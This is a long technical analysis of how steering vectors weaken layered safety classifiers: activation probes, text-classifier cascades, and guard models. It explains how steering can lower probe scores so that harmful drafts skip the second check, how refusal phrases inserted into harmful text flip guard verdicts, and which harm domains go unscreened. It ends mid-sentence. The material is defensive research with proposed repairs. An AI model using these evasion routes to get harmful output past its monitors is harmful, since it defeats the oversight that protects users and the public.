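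A cascade is not the same as two independent checks that can each block a response. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for testing computer security, gives the arithmetic for two stages whose errors are independent:

recall = r₁ · r₂, false-positive rate = φ₁ · φ₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the recalls of the two stages and φ₁ and φ₂ are their false-positive rates. Suppose the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and flags 10% of harmless ones, and the second catches 95% and flags 1%. The cascade then catches 93.1% and blocks only 0.1% of harmless exchanges. The second stage rescues harmless exchanges that the first one flagged, but it cannot rescue a harmful one that the first one missed, because it never sees it. If the second stage repeats the first one's mistakes, even the gain in false positives disappears.

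The cascade's recall can therefore never be higher than that of its first stage, which is the smaller and weaker model. If odd steered text lowered the first stage's recall from 98% to 70%, the cascade would catch at most 70% of harmful exchanges, however good the second stage was. A provider with a steering interface should measure the first stage's recall on steered text separately. It could also avoid the problem by sending requests that include a steering vector straight to the second stage, since its servers can identify them.

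Both stages of this cascade read only text. Anthropic then built a production system that replaces the first stage with a probe, which reads the activations that a steering vector changes.

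## Classifiers that read activations lose their independence

A model already computes its activations as it writes, so a probe that reads them needs almost no extra compute. Several large developers now use probes to screen traffic to their strongest models. But if a provider lets users steer a model guarded this way, the first condition of the argument no longer holds, because the probe reads activations that users have edited.

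### How a linear probe scores a token

The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built is linear, which is about as simple as a classifier can be. For each token k, it joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long vector aₖ and computes

zₖ = uᵀaₖ + b

where the weights u and the constant b come from training. Each number in the activations counts for or against harm, to a degree that its weight decides, and the probe adds everything up. The sum is a logit, which the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts into a probability. A logit of 0 means 50%, and a logit of 4 means 98%.

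One odd token can produce a high logit by accident, so in training the team averaged over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₖ = (zₖ + zₖ₋₁ + … + zₖ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 8 and its fifteen neighbours each score −2, the average is about −1.4 and the text looks harmless. Much shorter and much longer windows worked less well. The team uses a moving average instead of a fixed window in the running service, because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

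Training labels apply to whole exchanges, which is awkward for a probe that has to judge every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful later. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards 50% on the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. The team therefore multiplied the penalty at each token by a weight

cₖ = exp(z̄ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ)

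which is large only where the probe already suspects harm. The probe can then score the shared paragraph as harmless at almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm costs it a lot. In the team's comparison, this worked better than the running-maximum loss that Sharma and colleagues had used for their output classifier.

The paper calculates how much computation the probe needs on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 46 layers. Each token has 46 × 4,096 activation values, and the probe does one multiplication and one addition for each, or about 377,000 operations. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

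The probe was simple but accurate. The team tested it on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in any training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, a lower rate than with the smaller text classifier from the two-stage cascade and nearly as low as with the larger one.

The probe also made different mistakes from the text classifiers. Its scores correlated less with the larger text classifier's scores than the smaller text classifier's did. Averaging the probe's logit with the larger classifier's gave a much lower attack success rate than either alone. The team tuned the weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights worked almost as well.

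### Anthropic's production system

Anthropic's production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 puts such a probe in front of a text classifier. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes. When its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_text

The system blocks the response if the final score is too high. The team ran it in shadow mode on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

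Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 queries attacking the production system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no attack got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. That is about 0.5 vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries, compared with 0.9 for the text cascade. The production system uses much less compute and held up about as well against prompt attacks. The comparison doesn't show that the probe made the system more robust, because if the two systems had been equally vulnerable per query, the production system would still have had at most one of the six vulnerabilities found in the two systems combined about half the time.

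### Probes at Google and OpenAI

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes for detecting cyber attacks in user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its findings informed probes that now run in public versions of Gemini. The paper's probes differ from Anthropic's in two ways that matter for steering. They score only prompts, and they read activations from a single layer in the middle of the model.

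The team had the most difficulty with long prompts. It trained the probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly source code, with a harmful request somewhere in it. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of the attacks in long prompts.

The team's chosen design passes each activation through a small neural network. It then computes weighted averages within ten-token windows, with learned weights, and uses the highest average as its score. One harmful passage is therefore enough to raise the score, however much code surrounds it.

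The team compared this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to judge the same text. The table shows the share of attacks each missed.

| Type of attack | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn malicious over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that another model disguised as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

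The probe's error was 2.6% and Flash's was 2.0% on a combined score that weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. A cascade of the two, which sent about 8% of prompts on to Flash, had a lower error than either alone, though the error bars are wide. The team also says its techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

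This cascade has two thresholds. The probe allows prompts that score below the lower one, flags prompts that score above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain prompts in between to the language model.

OpenAI adopted activation classifiers in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), they guard Sol and Terra, the two more capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. They concentrate on sensitive domains and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. A separate scan can block unsafe output in "certain conversations". NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, says the activation classifier pauses the response while a separate check runs. If so, the classifier triggers a second stage, as in Anthropic's system. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI also uses activation classifiers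 to monitor its models' reasoning and tool use.

### What a steering vector does to the cascade

Anthropic and Google tested their probes against prompts and not against steering, so what follows is reasoning from how the systems work.

The argument for text classifiers treated the output check as a function g(x, y) of the prompt and the response. A probe adds a third input, the activations A, and these depend on the steering vector:

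g(x, y, A(x, y, v))

The same response to the same prompt can now get two different scores, depending on which vector was active while the model wrote it.

At the steered layer, adding αv to every activation changes every token's logit by the same amount, α · uᵀv, where u is the probe's weights for that layer. Averaging over 16 tokens removes an isolated spike but not this constant shift. The later layers then process the altered activations, so the probe's input from those layers also changes, in ways that are hard to predict. A random direction might therefore have a noticeable effect even though it is nearly perpendicular to the probe's weights, just as random directions weakened refusal in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments.

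If a steering vector raises the probe's score, Anthropic's system sends more harmless text to the text classifier, which costs money but blocks little of it. Google's design would flag some of those prompts without a second check. If the vector lowers the score, harmful text can reach the user without the text classifier running.

Steering is likely to make classifiers that read activations less reliable. Google's linear probe failed on long prompts, even though nobody had altered the model's internals, because it had not been trained on similar activations. Steering produces activations that are unfamiliar in a different way. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that an activation monitor depends on the internal geometry of one particular model version, whereas text guardrails work on prompts and outputs. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*,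 Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that altered activations can mislead probes and other activation monitors. They tested off-the-shelf monitors and note that a developer can train production probes to resist evasion. However, if users can steer with any vector, the developer has a wide range of altered activations to train against.

In the worked example, steering produced 170 harmful drafts, and a text classifier that read all of them and missed 5% let 8.5 through. Now put a probe in front of it. If the probe escalates a share e of the harmful drafts, the number that reach users is

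170 × (1 − 0.95e)

| Share of harmful drafts escalated | Blocked | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 161.5 | 8.5 |
| 98% | 158 | 12 |
| 50% | 81 | 89 |
| 10% | 16 | 154 |

At 50%, the text classifier checks 85 drafts and catches about 81 of them. Users receive the other 4 and the 85 it never checked, about 89 in all, or ten times as many as before. Improving the text classifier would hardly help, since 85 would still reach users even if it were perfect. The 50% is an assumption, but a provider could measure the real figure by scoring the same harmful text with and without its users' vectors.

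Escalation doesn't fully remove the problem, because the probe supplies 55% of the final score. Suppose the system escalates at a probe logit above −2 and blocks at a final logit above 0 (both thresholds are invented). For an exchange that only just qualifies for escalation, the text classifier then has to give a logit of about 2.4, a 92% probability of harm, before the system blocks it. On its own, the text classifier would need to give only 50%.

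The probe complemented the text classifier well against prompt attacks because the two made different mistakes. That difference helps less under steering, where the probe can fail along with the model's refusals and the text classifier may never run.

### Scoring the text again without the vector

A provider can keep the probe by running the model twice. The model first writes its response with the user's steering vector on. The provider then runs the same model over the prompt x and the finished response y with the vector off, and the probe reads the activations from this second pass. Those activations depend only on x and y, so the model and probe together act as a text classifier.

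Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on activations computed by running the model over existing synthetic exchanges. A clean pass over a steered response computes activations in the same way, so it should suit the probe well, though the response itself may still be odd.

The disadvantage is that the model has to process the text a second time, whereas a probe normally needs little compute because it reuses activations the guarded model has already produced. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* estimates that monitoring with a comparably capable model can as much as double the compute required. The real increase is probably smaller, because a model can process existing text in parallel instead of one token at a time, but a small text classifier would still use much less compute.

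If a service displays responses as the model writes them, the provider could run the clean pass in batches, a few tokens behind the steered pass, much as the exchange classifier runs. The provider would then have to keep the two passes' stored intermediate results separate, because reusing any from the steered pass would bring the vector back into the clean one. Mistakes of this sort do happen, and Cunningham and colleagues found during their own red-teaming that infrastructure bugs could act as effective jailbreaks.

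### Probing below the steered layer

Using a probe that reads only the layers below the steered one is a fix that takes less compute and needs no second pass. Kowalski and colleagues note that a layer cannot affect the layers before it. A vector added at layer 16 therefore changes the activations at layer 16 and above, while those at layers 1 to 15 still depend only on the tokens. The probe still responds to harmful words in a steered response, since those words are part of the model's input for the next token.

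A classifier that reads only the lower layers will probably be less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues got their 1.4% attack success rate by using every layer, and the rate rose as they used fewer. They didn't report the effect of losing the upper layers in particular. Google's probe did reasonably well with one middle layer, which is somewhat encouraging, but it scored prompts for only one kind of misuse.

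This repair also depends on where users steer. If they always steer at layer 16 of a 32-layer model, the provider can train one probe on the first 15 layers. If they can choose the layer, the provider could train a probe for each possible cut-off and pick the right one for each request, which is practical because linear probes take little compute to train. But every probe would need its own threshold and tests, and those that read only a few layers might perform poorly. If a user steers the first layer, the probe has no earlier layers to read. The repair therefore works only if the provider sets a lowest layer that users may steer.

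Kowalski and colleagues recommend something similar for a different purpose. They found that models' control over their own activations was strongest in the deeper half of the network, and suggest that probes could read at depths where the model has little control. A probe confined to the lower layers would help with both problems.

### Running text classifiers on all traffic

The provider can also leave the probe out of the decision and have text classifiers read everything. Cunningham and colleagues published how much computation this takes, in a table that sets the computation used by the older pair of input and output classifiers to 100.

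| System | What reads every exchange | Relative computation | Can a steering vector change what it reads directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Text classifiers | 100 | No |
| Exchange classifier | Text classifier | 150 | No |
| Two-stage text cascade | Small text classifier | 27.8 | No |
| Production system | Probe | 3.5 | Yes |

The text cascade costs eight times as much as the production system. Most of the extra money pays for a small classifier that reads all traffic without relying on the activations. This classifier accounts for about 77% of the cascade's cost.

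The text cascade may still be acceptable even though it takes about eight times as much computation as the production system. Sharma and colleagues' original system added about 23% to the computation needed to run the guarded model. If the older pair in this table adds a similar share, the text cascade adds about 6% and the production system a bit under 1%. The conversion is rough because the systems guard different models.

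The figure of 150 is for a classifier built on Claude Haiku 3.5, so it overstates the compute a single text classifier would need today. The team says its newer classifier, built on Haiku 4.5, uses a third as much, which would bring the figure to about 50. Nearly all of the production system's 3.5 comes from running a Haiku 4.5 classifier over 5.5% of traffic, which scales to about 64 for all traffic. By either estimate, one good text classifier reading everything uses about twice as much compute as the text cascade, but it avoids the cascade's weaker first stage.

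The provider doesn't have to pay this for every user, either. It can keep the probe for ordinary traffic and send only steered requests straight to the text classifier. If 2% of requests were steered, the total would be

0.98 × 3.5 + 0.02 × 64 ≈ 4.7

or about a third more than the production system costs now, and far less than running the text cascade on everything. At 10%, it would be about 9.6.

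The provider also has to change how it decides what to block for those requests. If it keeps the 0.55 weight on the probe, a misleading probe score can still cancel a correct text score. Dropping the probe gives steered users a somewhat weaker check than everyone else, since the combination did better than the text classifier alone on unsteered exchanges. A compromise is to block a response if either the text classifier or the probe gives it a high harm score. A steering vector could then make the probe useless or cause false alarms, but it could not use the probe to get harmful text past the text classifier.

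This repair requires the least engineering of the three because it doesn't depend on which layer users steer or on keeping two passes of the same model separate. It also costs little to run if steering is a small part of the service's traffic. Its miss rate is the same as the text classifier's.

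## How well classifiers read text from a steered model

Most published miss rates for text classifiers were measured on text from unsteered models. Whether steering raises these rates depends on how it changes the features that classifiers rely on.

### What steered answers look like

Korznikov and colleagues describe two patterns in the harmful answers they got with the "brand identity" feature. Some answers opened with a disclaimer and then complied, which some testers call hedged compliance. Others presented the harmful material as a hypothetical case or as background for a story. Unsteered models also do both, so a classifier that handles such answers badly has a weakness even without steering. Korznikov and colleagues give examples of each pattern but no counts, so it's hard to say how much more common steering makes them.

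Some evidence suggests that fictional framing makes harm harder to spot. In Google's tests on cyber attack prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed those disguised as stories more than twice as often as short, plain ones. The tests didn't cover responses, but a classifier that reads responses faces a similar problem.

Strong steering also produces incoherent text. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B towards a compliant persona and gave each model 313 harmful requests. The steered Llama model refused 1.6% of the requests, but Zhong and Li counted only 42% of its responses as harmful. The other 56% were neither refusals nor harmful by their measures, and they describe such responses as typically incoherent or off-topic. For Qwen, 30% of responses were harmful and 38% were neither refusals nor harmful. The same steering left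 the answers to 50 harmless questions entirely coherent, so a provider that tested a vector only on harmless questions would miss this incoherence.

Incoherent text is less useful to someone who wants to do harm, so it matters less if a classifier misses it. But it complicates the measurements. Korznikov and colleagues used a judge instructed to count incoherent or repetitive responses as safe even if they mentioned harmful facts, though a user could still pick a usable instruction out of a garbled answer. Zhong and Li counted a response as harmful only if at least one of two classifiers flagged it, so their leftover group mixes incoherent responses with any harmful ones that both classifiers missed.

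Korznikov and colleagues classify steered text with Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model given a page of written rules, including one to ignore disclaimers. People agreed with 94% of its flags, which suggests that a fairly small model can recognise harm in steered text with few false positives. That figure doesn't measure recall, the share of harmful responses the judge catches. Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 steered responses and is right about 940 of them. If 2% of the other 9,000 are harmful, its recall is 940/1,120, or 84%. If 10% are, its recall is 51%.

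### Refusal phrases that make harmful text look safe

Hedged compliance could be a serious problem for classifiers that have learned to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, tested nine open classifiers from six families for this weakness. They inserted a stock refusal sentence into harmful responses from two public test sets, 282 from WildGuardTest and 394 from the Aegis2 test set. They changed nothing else, so a good classifier should have given the same verdict.

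Their measure, the detection failure rate, is

F = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₚ Iᵢₚ

where N is the number of harmful responses, and Iᵢₚ is 1 if the classifier called response i harmful on its own but harmless once it contained phrase p, and 0 otherwise. The maximum runs over three refusal phrases, so a response counts as a failure if any of the three changes the verdict. As a control, the team repeated the test with three sentences that were not refusals. The table gives the results on WildGuardTest with the phrase at the start of the response.

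| Classifier | Recall on unchanged responses | Verdicts lost to refusal phrases | Verdicts lost to control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
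| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

All the percentages are shares of the same 282 responses, so they can be subtracted from one another. WildGuard caught 67% of the harmful responses when they were unchanged, but only about 30% were still caught whichever refusal phrase the team added. The best of the nine classifiers, Qwen3Guard 8B, still caught 75%, and control sentences alone would have caused most of its drop.

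The likely cause is the training data. Builders of such datasets often have safety-trained models write the harmless responses and models without safety training write the harmful ones, so almost all refusals are labeled harmless. In WildGuardMix, WildGuard's training data, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of these are labeled "unharmful". In GuardReasoner's training data, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A classifier can do well on such data by detecting refusal wording and ignoring what follows.

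The two Nemotron classifiers were trained on the Aegis2 dataset or one derived from it. The builders of Aegis2 had added 5,200 harmless responses that offered other help, explained the danger or changed the subject. Refusal phrases hurt the classifiers' performance barely more than the control sentences did. The comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the classifiers also differ in other ways.

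Anthropic's classifiers could have a similar gap, because removing accidental refusals from their synthetic training examples may have made harmful text with refusal wording scarce. Feng and colleagues tested only open classifiers, so their results don't show whether Anthropic's have this gap.

Feng and colleagues did not test steered text, but their results are relevant because hedged compliance also combines refusal wording with harmful content in one response. The effect depends heavily on how the disclaimer is worded. For WildGuard, fragments of a refusal reversed 5–16% of verdicts, whereas the three complete refusals reversed 20–38%. A control sentence that only mentioned safety considerations reversed at most 4.6% for any classifier. Korznikov and colleagues show some steered answers that open with something close to a refusal and others that only say the content is educational or hypothetical.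 The second kind should mislead these classifiers less.

The effect on overall recall also depends on how many steered answers open with a full refusal. One refusal phrase reversed 26% of WildGuard's verdicts on average and 3% of Qwen3Guard 8B's. If a fifth of steered answers opened this way, WildGuard's recall would fall by about 5 percentage points and Qwen3Guard's by about 0.6. A provider could keep this problem small by choosing its classifier carefully.

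Smaller classifiers were generally more vulnerable. In each of the three families with two sizes, the smaller version lost 6 to 7 percentage points more verdicts on average than the larger one. This is a problem for cascades, because hedged answers are most likely to get past the smaller first stage, and the system has no second chance to catch them.

Scoring a response during generation should help with some of these answers. In Feng and colleagues' tests, refusal phrases at the end of a response also worked, changing an average of 12% of verdicts on WildGuardTest and 25% on Aegis2 for seven of the classifiers. Those classifiers read the whole response before giving a verdict. If a classifier scores every token and the provider stops the response at the first high score, a disclaimer at the end comes too late to affect the outcome. A disclaimer at the start could still lower all the scores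 that follow it.

Feng and colleagues also found a remedy that needs no retraining. They collected up to 300 cases for each classifier in which a refusal phrase had reversed a correct verdict, and 150 ordinary responses. They then searched for a small set of the classifier's attention heads and neurons that could reproduce the mistake while the rest still gave correct verdicts. Finally, they permanently switched off that set, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the heads and neurons, depending on the classifier.

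Across the seven treated classifiers, the average failure rate for opening phrases fell from 16.4% to 3.4% on WildGuardTest and from 20.4% to 4.1% on Aegis2. Average recall on unchanged responses rose from 71.6% to 76.7% on WildGuardTest and from 75.6% to 82.3% on Aegis2, possibly because some of the original harmful responses already contained hedges that had misled the classifiers. The main limitation is that the team tested the remedy with the same three phrases it had used to build it, although in new positions and on new datasets. A steered model would phrase its disclaimers in many other ways.

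A provider that rechecks only the responses labeled as refusals would miss many of these mistakes. Among the five classifiers that give a separate refusal label, a phrase that changed the harm verdict to harmless also changed the refusal label to "refusal" in only 19–66% of cases, depending on the classifier. The classifiers labeled the rest as harmless answers that did not refuse.

### Where classifiers disagree

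Feng and colleagues tested classifiers on ordinary harmful responses with one sentence added, while Zhong and Li ran several classifiers on text from models they had steered. Llama Guard 3 labelled each request and response together as safe or unsafe. StrongREJECT, a classifier for judging jailbreaks, scored each response from 0 to 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the amount of harmful information in the response from 0 (none) to 3 (several concrete steps that would materially help), with instructions not to lower the score for disclaimers. Zhong and Li also tested adding a second vector, intended to restore refusal, at an earlier layer.

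| Model and steering | Llama Guard 3: unsafe | StrongREJECT: average score | GPT-4o: average rating (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, compliant persona | 41.9% | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Llama, persona and early refusal vector | 98.1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen, none | 4.8% | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Qwen, compliant persona | 33.5% | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Qwen, persona and early refusal vector | 78.3% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

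The classifiers roughly agree on unsteered models but disagree widely on steered ones. The steered Llama model's responses averaged 0.07 on StrongREJECT, so at most 14% of them can have scored above 0.5. Llama Guard labeled 42% unsafe, so at least 28% were unsafe according to Llama Guard but scored 0.5 or lower on StrongREJECT. With the second vector, Llama Guard flagged nearly every Llama response, while GPT-4o found almost no harmful information in any of them. Llama Guard may have flagged these responses because the requests were harmful and the responses didn't clearly refuse.

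Blocking a useless answer to a harmful request does a provider little harm. The disagreement matters more for testing. If a team used Llama Guard's labels on steered responses to test another classifier, it would count that classifier as missing harmful text when it had correctly passed harmless nonsense.

We can't work out Llama Guard's recall from the published averages either. The steered Qwen model's responses had an average rating of 0.99. Llama Guard may have caught every response with real operational detail and passed only generic background, which GPT-4o rates as 1. But it's also possible that half of the responses contained operational detail, rated 2, and the rest contained nothing relevant, in which case Llama Guard missed at least a third of the harmful responses. We could calculate recall if we had the rating and Llama Guard's verdict for each response.

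The results for models that have lost their refusals in another way look better. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, edited the weights of ten open models to remove refusal, which produced 42 edited models, and gave each one 972 harmful prompts. The edits were permanent and Young added no steering vectors. Several judges then read the same responses, and Young measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

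κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of responses on which two judges agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

WildGuard and Qwen3Guard agreed well on whether the edited models had refused, with a κ of 0.82. Agreement between refusal-keyword matching and WildGuard fell from a κ of 0.73 before editing to 0.39 after. Over full responses, keyword matching gave a refusal rate 8.4 percentage points higher than WildGuard's, largely because the edited models often put safety remarks late in long answers that WildGuard treated as compliance. Late disclaimers therefore did not always mislead WildGuard, although its results on inserted phrases might suggest they would.

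The agreement between the two classifiers is only weak evidence that they were right. Nobody has validated WildGuard against human labels on the outputs of edited models, and Young did no human audit. In earlier work that Young cites, WildGuard agreed with human labels at a κ of 0.61. The figures come from different sets of responses, but if WildGuard agrees better with another classifier than with people, the two classifiers probably share some mistakes. Young also mentions a hand audit which found that a language model judge counted too many answers wrapped in disclaimers as refusals. Feng and colleagues found errors in the same direction.

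Edited models may also be easier to judge than steered ones. At most 0.6% of any edited model's responses were empty, repetitive or unprintable, while 56% of the steered Llama model's responses fell into Zhong and Li's leftover group. That group is defined more broadly, but the gap is large. Good agreement on edited models therefore doesn't guarantee good agreement when users choose the vectors and strengths.

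### Measuring recall when the model no longer refuses

The most direct test of a text classifier as a backstop would run it behind a model that doesn't refuse and measure its recall, the share of harmful responses it catches. Recall is easy to confuse with the results of other tests. A test with the classifiers switched off measures how often the model complies and what it is capable of, but not the classifier's recall. A test of the full system with refusals intact measures both safeguards together. If no harmful text gets through, the model may have refused every request, leaving the classifier no harmful text to catch.

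Anthropic's comparison on the red-teamers' prompts comes close to testing how well classifiers read text from a steered model, but the team ran the classifiers only with the refusing model. It therefore did not measure what share of the helpful-only model's harmful responses the classifiers would catch.

Testing classifiers on steered text is relatively easy because they need only the prompt and the response. A provider can generate responses from its steered model once, internally and with the classifiers off, and then run any classifier over the saved text, including updated versions. Transcripts from tests that outside evaluators have already run with classifiers off could be used the same way, if the evaluators kept them.

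Finding out which responses are actually harmful is the expensive part. Young suggests that people label a random sample of the responses on which judges disagree, and a smaller sample of those on which they agree. Labeling 100 disagreements would measure an error rate near 10% to within about ±6 percentage points, and labeling 50 agreements would help reveal mistakes the judges share. With 200 steered responses that people have confirmed as harmful, the provider could measure a miss rate of 5% to within about ±3 points and one of 20% to within about ±5.5, which is enough to tell the two apart.

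Those margins hold only if the responses are independent. Two hundred answers generated with one steering vector may share a style of disclaimer, so the classifier could catch or miss nearly all of them. The provider would learn more by testing a few answers from each of many vectors, at different strengths.

### Training classifiers on steered text

If a classifier misses too much steered text, the obvious remedy is to train it on some. A provider with a steering interface can generate as much of this text as it wants, but training on more of it doesn't always improve the classifier.

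Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, tested whether steered responses make good training data for classifiers that detect four kinds of bad output: toxic text, hallucinations, sycophancy, and summaries or answers that contradict their source. They steered OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using four methods of finding steering vectors, and needed only 456 real examples per kind of output to build and tune the vectors. They then replaced the bad examples in an existing training set with steered ones, trained a classifier and tested it on real examples. For comparison, they did the same with bad examples they got by prompting the model.

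Steered examples produced a better classifier than prompted examples did for three of the four kinds of output. But only 41 of the 136 combinations of steering settings beat prompting, so a provider that guessed at the settings would probably have done better with prompting.

Strength was a large part of the difficulty. As the team steered harder, more responses showed the intended behaviour, but they became less coherent and more alike. In one set of runs, the resulting classifier was best at a moderate strength. The team therefore recommends choosing settings by the harmonic mean of three scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

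H = 3 / (1/s + 1/c + 1/d)

where s measures how often steering succeeds, c measures coherence and d measures diversity. The harmonic mean punishes a single bad score. Responses that score 0.9 on success and coherence but 0.1 on diversity get about 0.25, though their ordinary average is 0.63. Responses that score 0.6 on all three get 0.6. This combined score tracked the quality of the resulting classifier more consistently than success and coherence alone, and it is much cheaper to compute than training a classifier for every setting.

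Deshpande and colleagues trained on steered text to detect ordinary bad outputs, whereas the provider wants to detect harmful steered outputs, so the experiment doesn't directly answer the provider's question. None of the four kinds of output in the experiment involved helping with weapons or fraud. Encouragingly, what a classifier learned from steered text carried over to ordinary text, which suggests that the two have a lot in common. But what a classifier learns from ordinary text could carry over less well to steered text, especially for hedged and fictional answers.

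The provider would also want its training data to cover a wider range of steering strengths than the team's recipe favours. Users won't choose the settings that make the best training examples, so the classifier should see some of the clumsy text that strong steering produces.

The training data also needs harmless steered responses. If every steered example were harmful, the classifier could learn that odd text is dangerous and block people who steer a model for ordinary reasons. Treating refusals as safe is the same kind of shortcut, so the harmful examples should include hedged answers. The labels should come from people or from a judge that refusal wording doesn't mislead, because a classifier trained on WildGuard's verdicts could inherit its mistakes.

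Finally, the provider should keep some vectors out of the training data and measure recall on those, because a classifier that does well only on the vectors it was trained on would be of little use when users can enter their own.

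## Harm that screening the text does not catch

Even a classifier that judged steered text perfectly would stop harm only if the harm reached it as text, the words revealed it, and its rules covered it. Refusal training covers more, because it applies, at least roughly, to anything the model recognises as harmful. When steering weakens refusals, a text classifier cannot catch some of the harm that they used to stop.

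### Domains without a strong classifier

The best red-teaming results for text classifiers cover one family of risks. Cunningham and colleagues wrote their classifiers' constitution around chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and chose target questions on the same subjects. The low rates of successful attack they found therefore don't show how well text classifiers block fraud, harassment or malware, which developers also train models to refuse.

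Developers have since widened their coverage. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) lists three areas that automated checks block for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026: offensive cybersecurity, biology and life sciences, and attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking. Anthropic's launch post also names chemistry and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). By September, an Anthropic help page also mentioned a classifier for frontier LLM development.

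OpenAI has concentrated on preventing hacking because of what GPT-6 Astra can do. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes several layers of protection against cyber misuse, including refusals, classifiers that screen the service, and offline detection of abusers.

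Neither fraud nor harassment appears on these lists. The lists aren't exhaustive (one comes from a billing guide), so both companies may screen for more than they publish. Still, it makes sense to build the strongest classifiers for harms that could be catastrophic. A company that does so relies on the model's own refusals to prevent much ordinary crime, including fraud, the category in which Korznikov and colleagues' steered Llama model complied most often.

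Missing coverage lowers recall in the same way as missed detections. If a share c of harmful drafts falls in the domains that a classifier covers, and the classifier catches a share r of those, then

overall recall = c · r

Suppose 30% of the 170 harmful drafts in the worked example concern weapons, and the provider has only a weapons classifier with 95% recall. It catches about 48 drafts, and users receive the other 122. Overall recall is 28.5%, and a perfect weapons classifier would raise it only to 30%.

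A general-purpose classifier would help more. The nine open ones that Feng and colleagues tested caught between 62% and 81% of the unchanged harmful responses in one public test set. If the provider ran one on the other 119 drafts, users would receive between 25 and 48 harmful responses in all, assuming it classified steered text as accurately as ordinary text. So a provider with a steering interface probably needs a broad classifier, even a mediocre one, in addition to its strong narrow one, even if the narrow one was enough while refusals worked.

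### When the same answer suits two users

Some harm doesn't show in the text because it depends on who is reading. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so does someone who wants to modify a virus to evade the immune system. Both would receive the same answer, so even a perfect text classifier could not tell the two cases apart. Safety systems can look for clues in the rest of the conversation, but the user wrote those clues and may have invented them. Wybitul proposes, but does not test, giving sensitive material only to vetted users.

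According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, partly because beneficial uses are hard to distinguish from harmful ones. The service passed the blocked queries to a less capable model.

*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) works out how much help a provider must give attackers in such cases. Its running example is a request to analyse a security flaw, which could come from an authorised tester or from an intruder. The paper lists the possible answers and scores each from 0 to 1 for its value to either person. These scores are invented for illustration:

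| Answer | Value to the tester | Value to the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| General advice on protection | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Explanation of the flaw's cause | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Complete working exploit | 1 | 0.95 |

A safeguard chooses among the answers, possibly at random, giving answer a with probability μ(a). If the provider wants testers to get an average value of at least q, the least help it can give an intruder who receives the same mix of answers is

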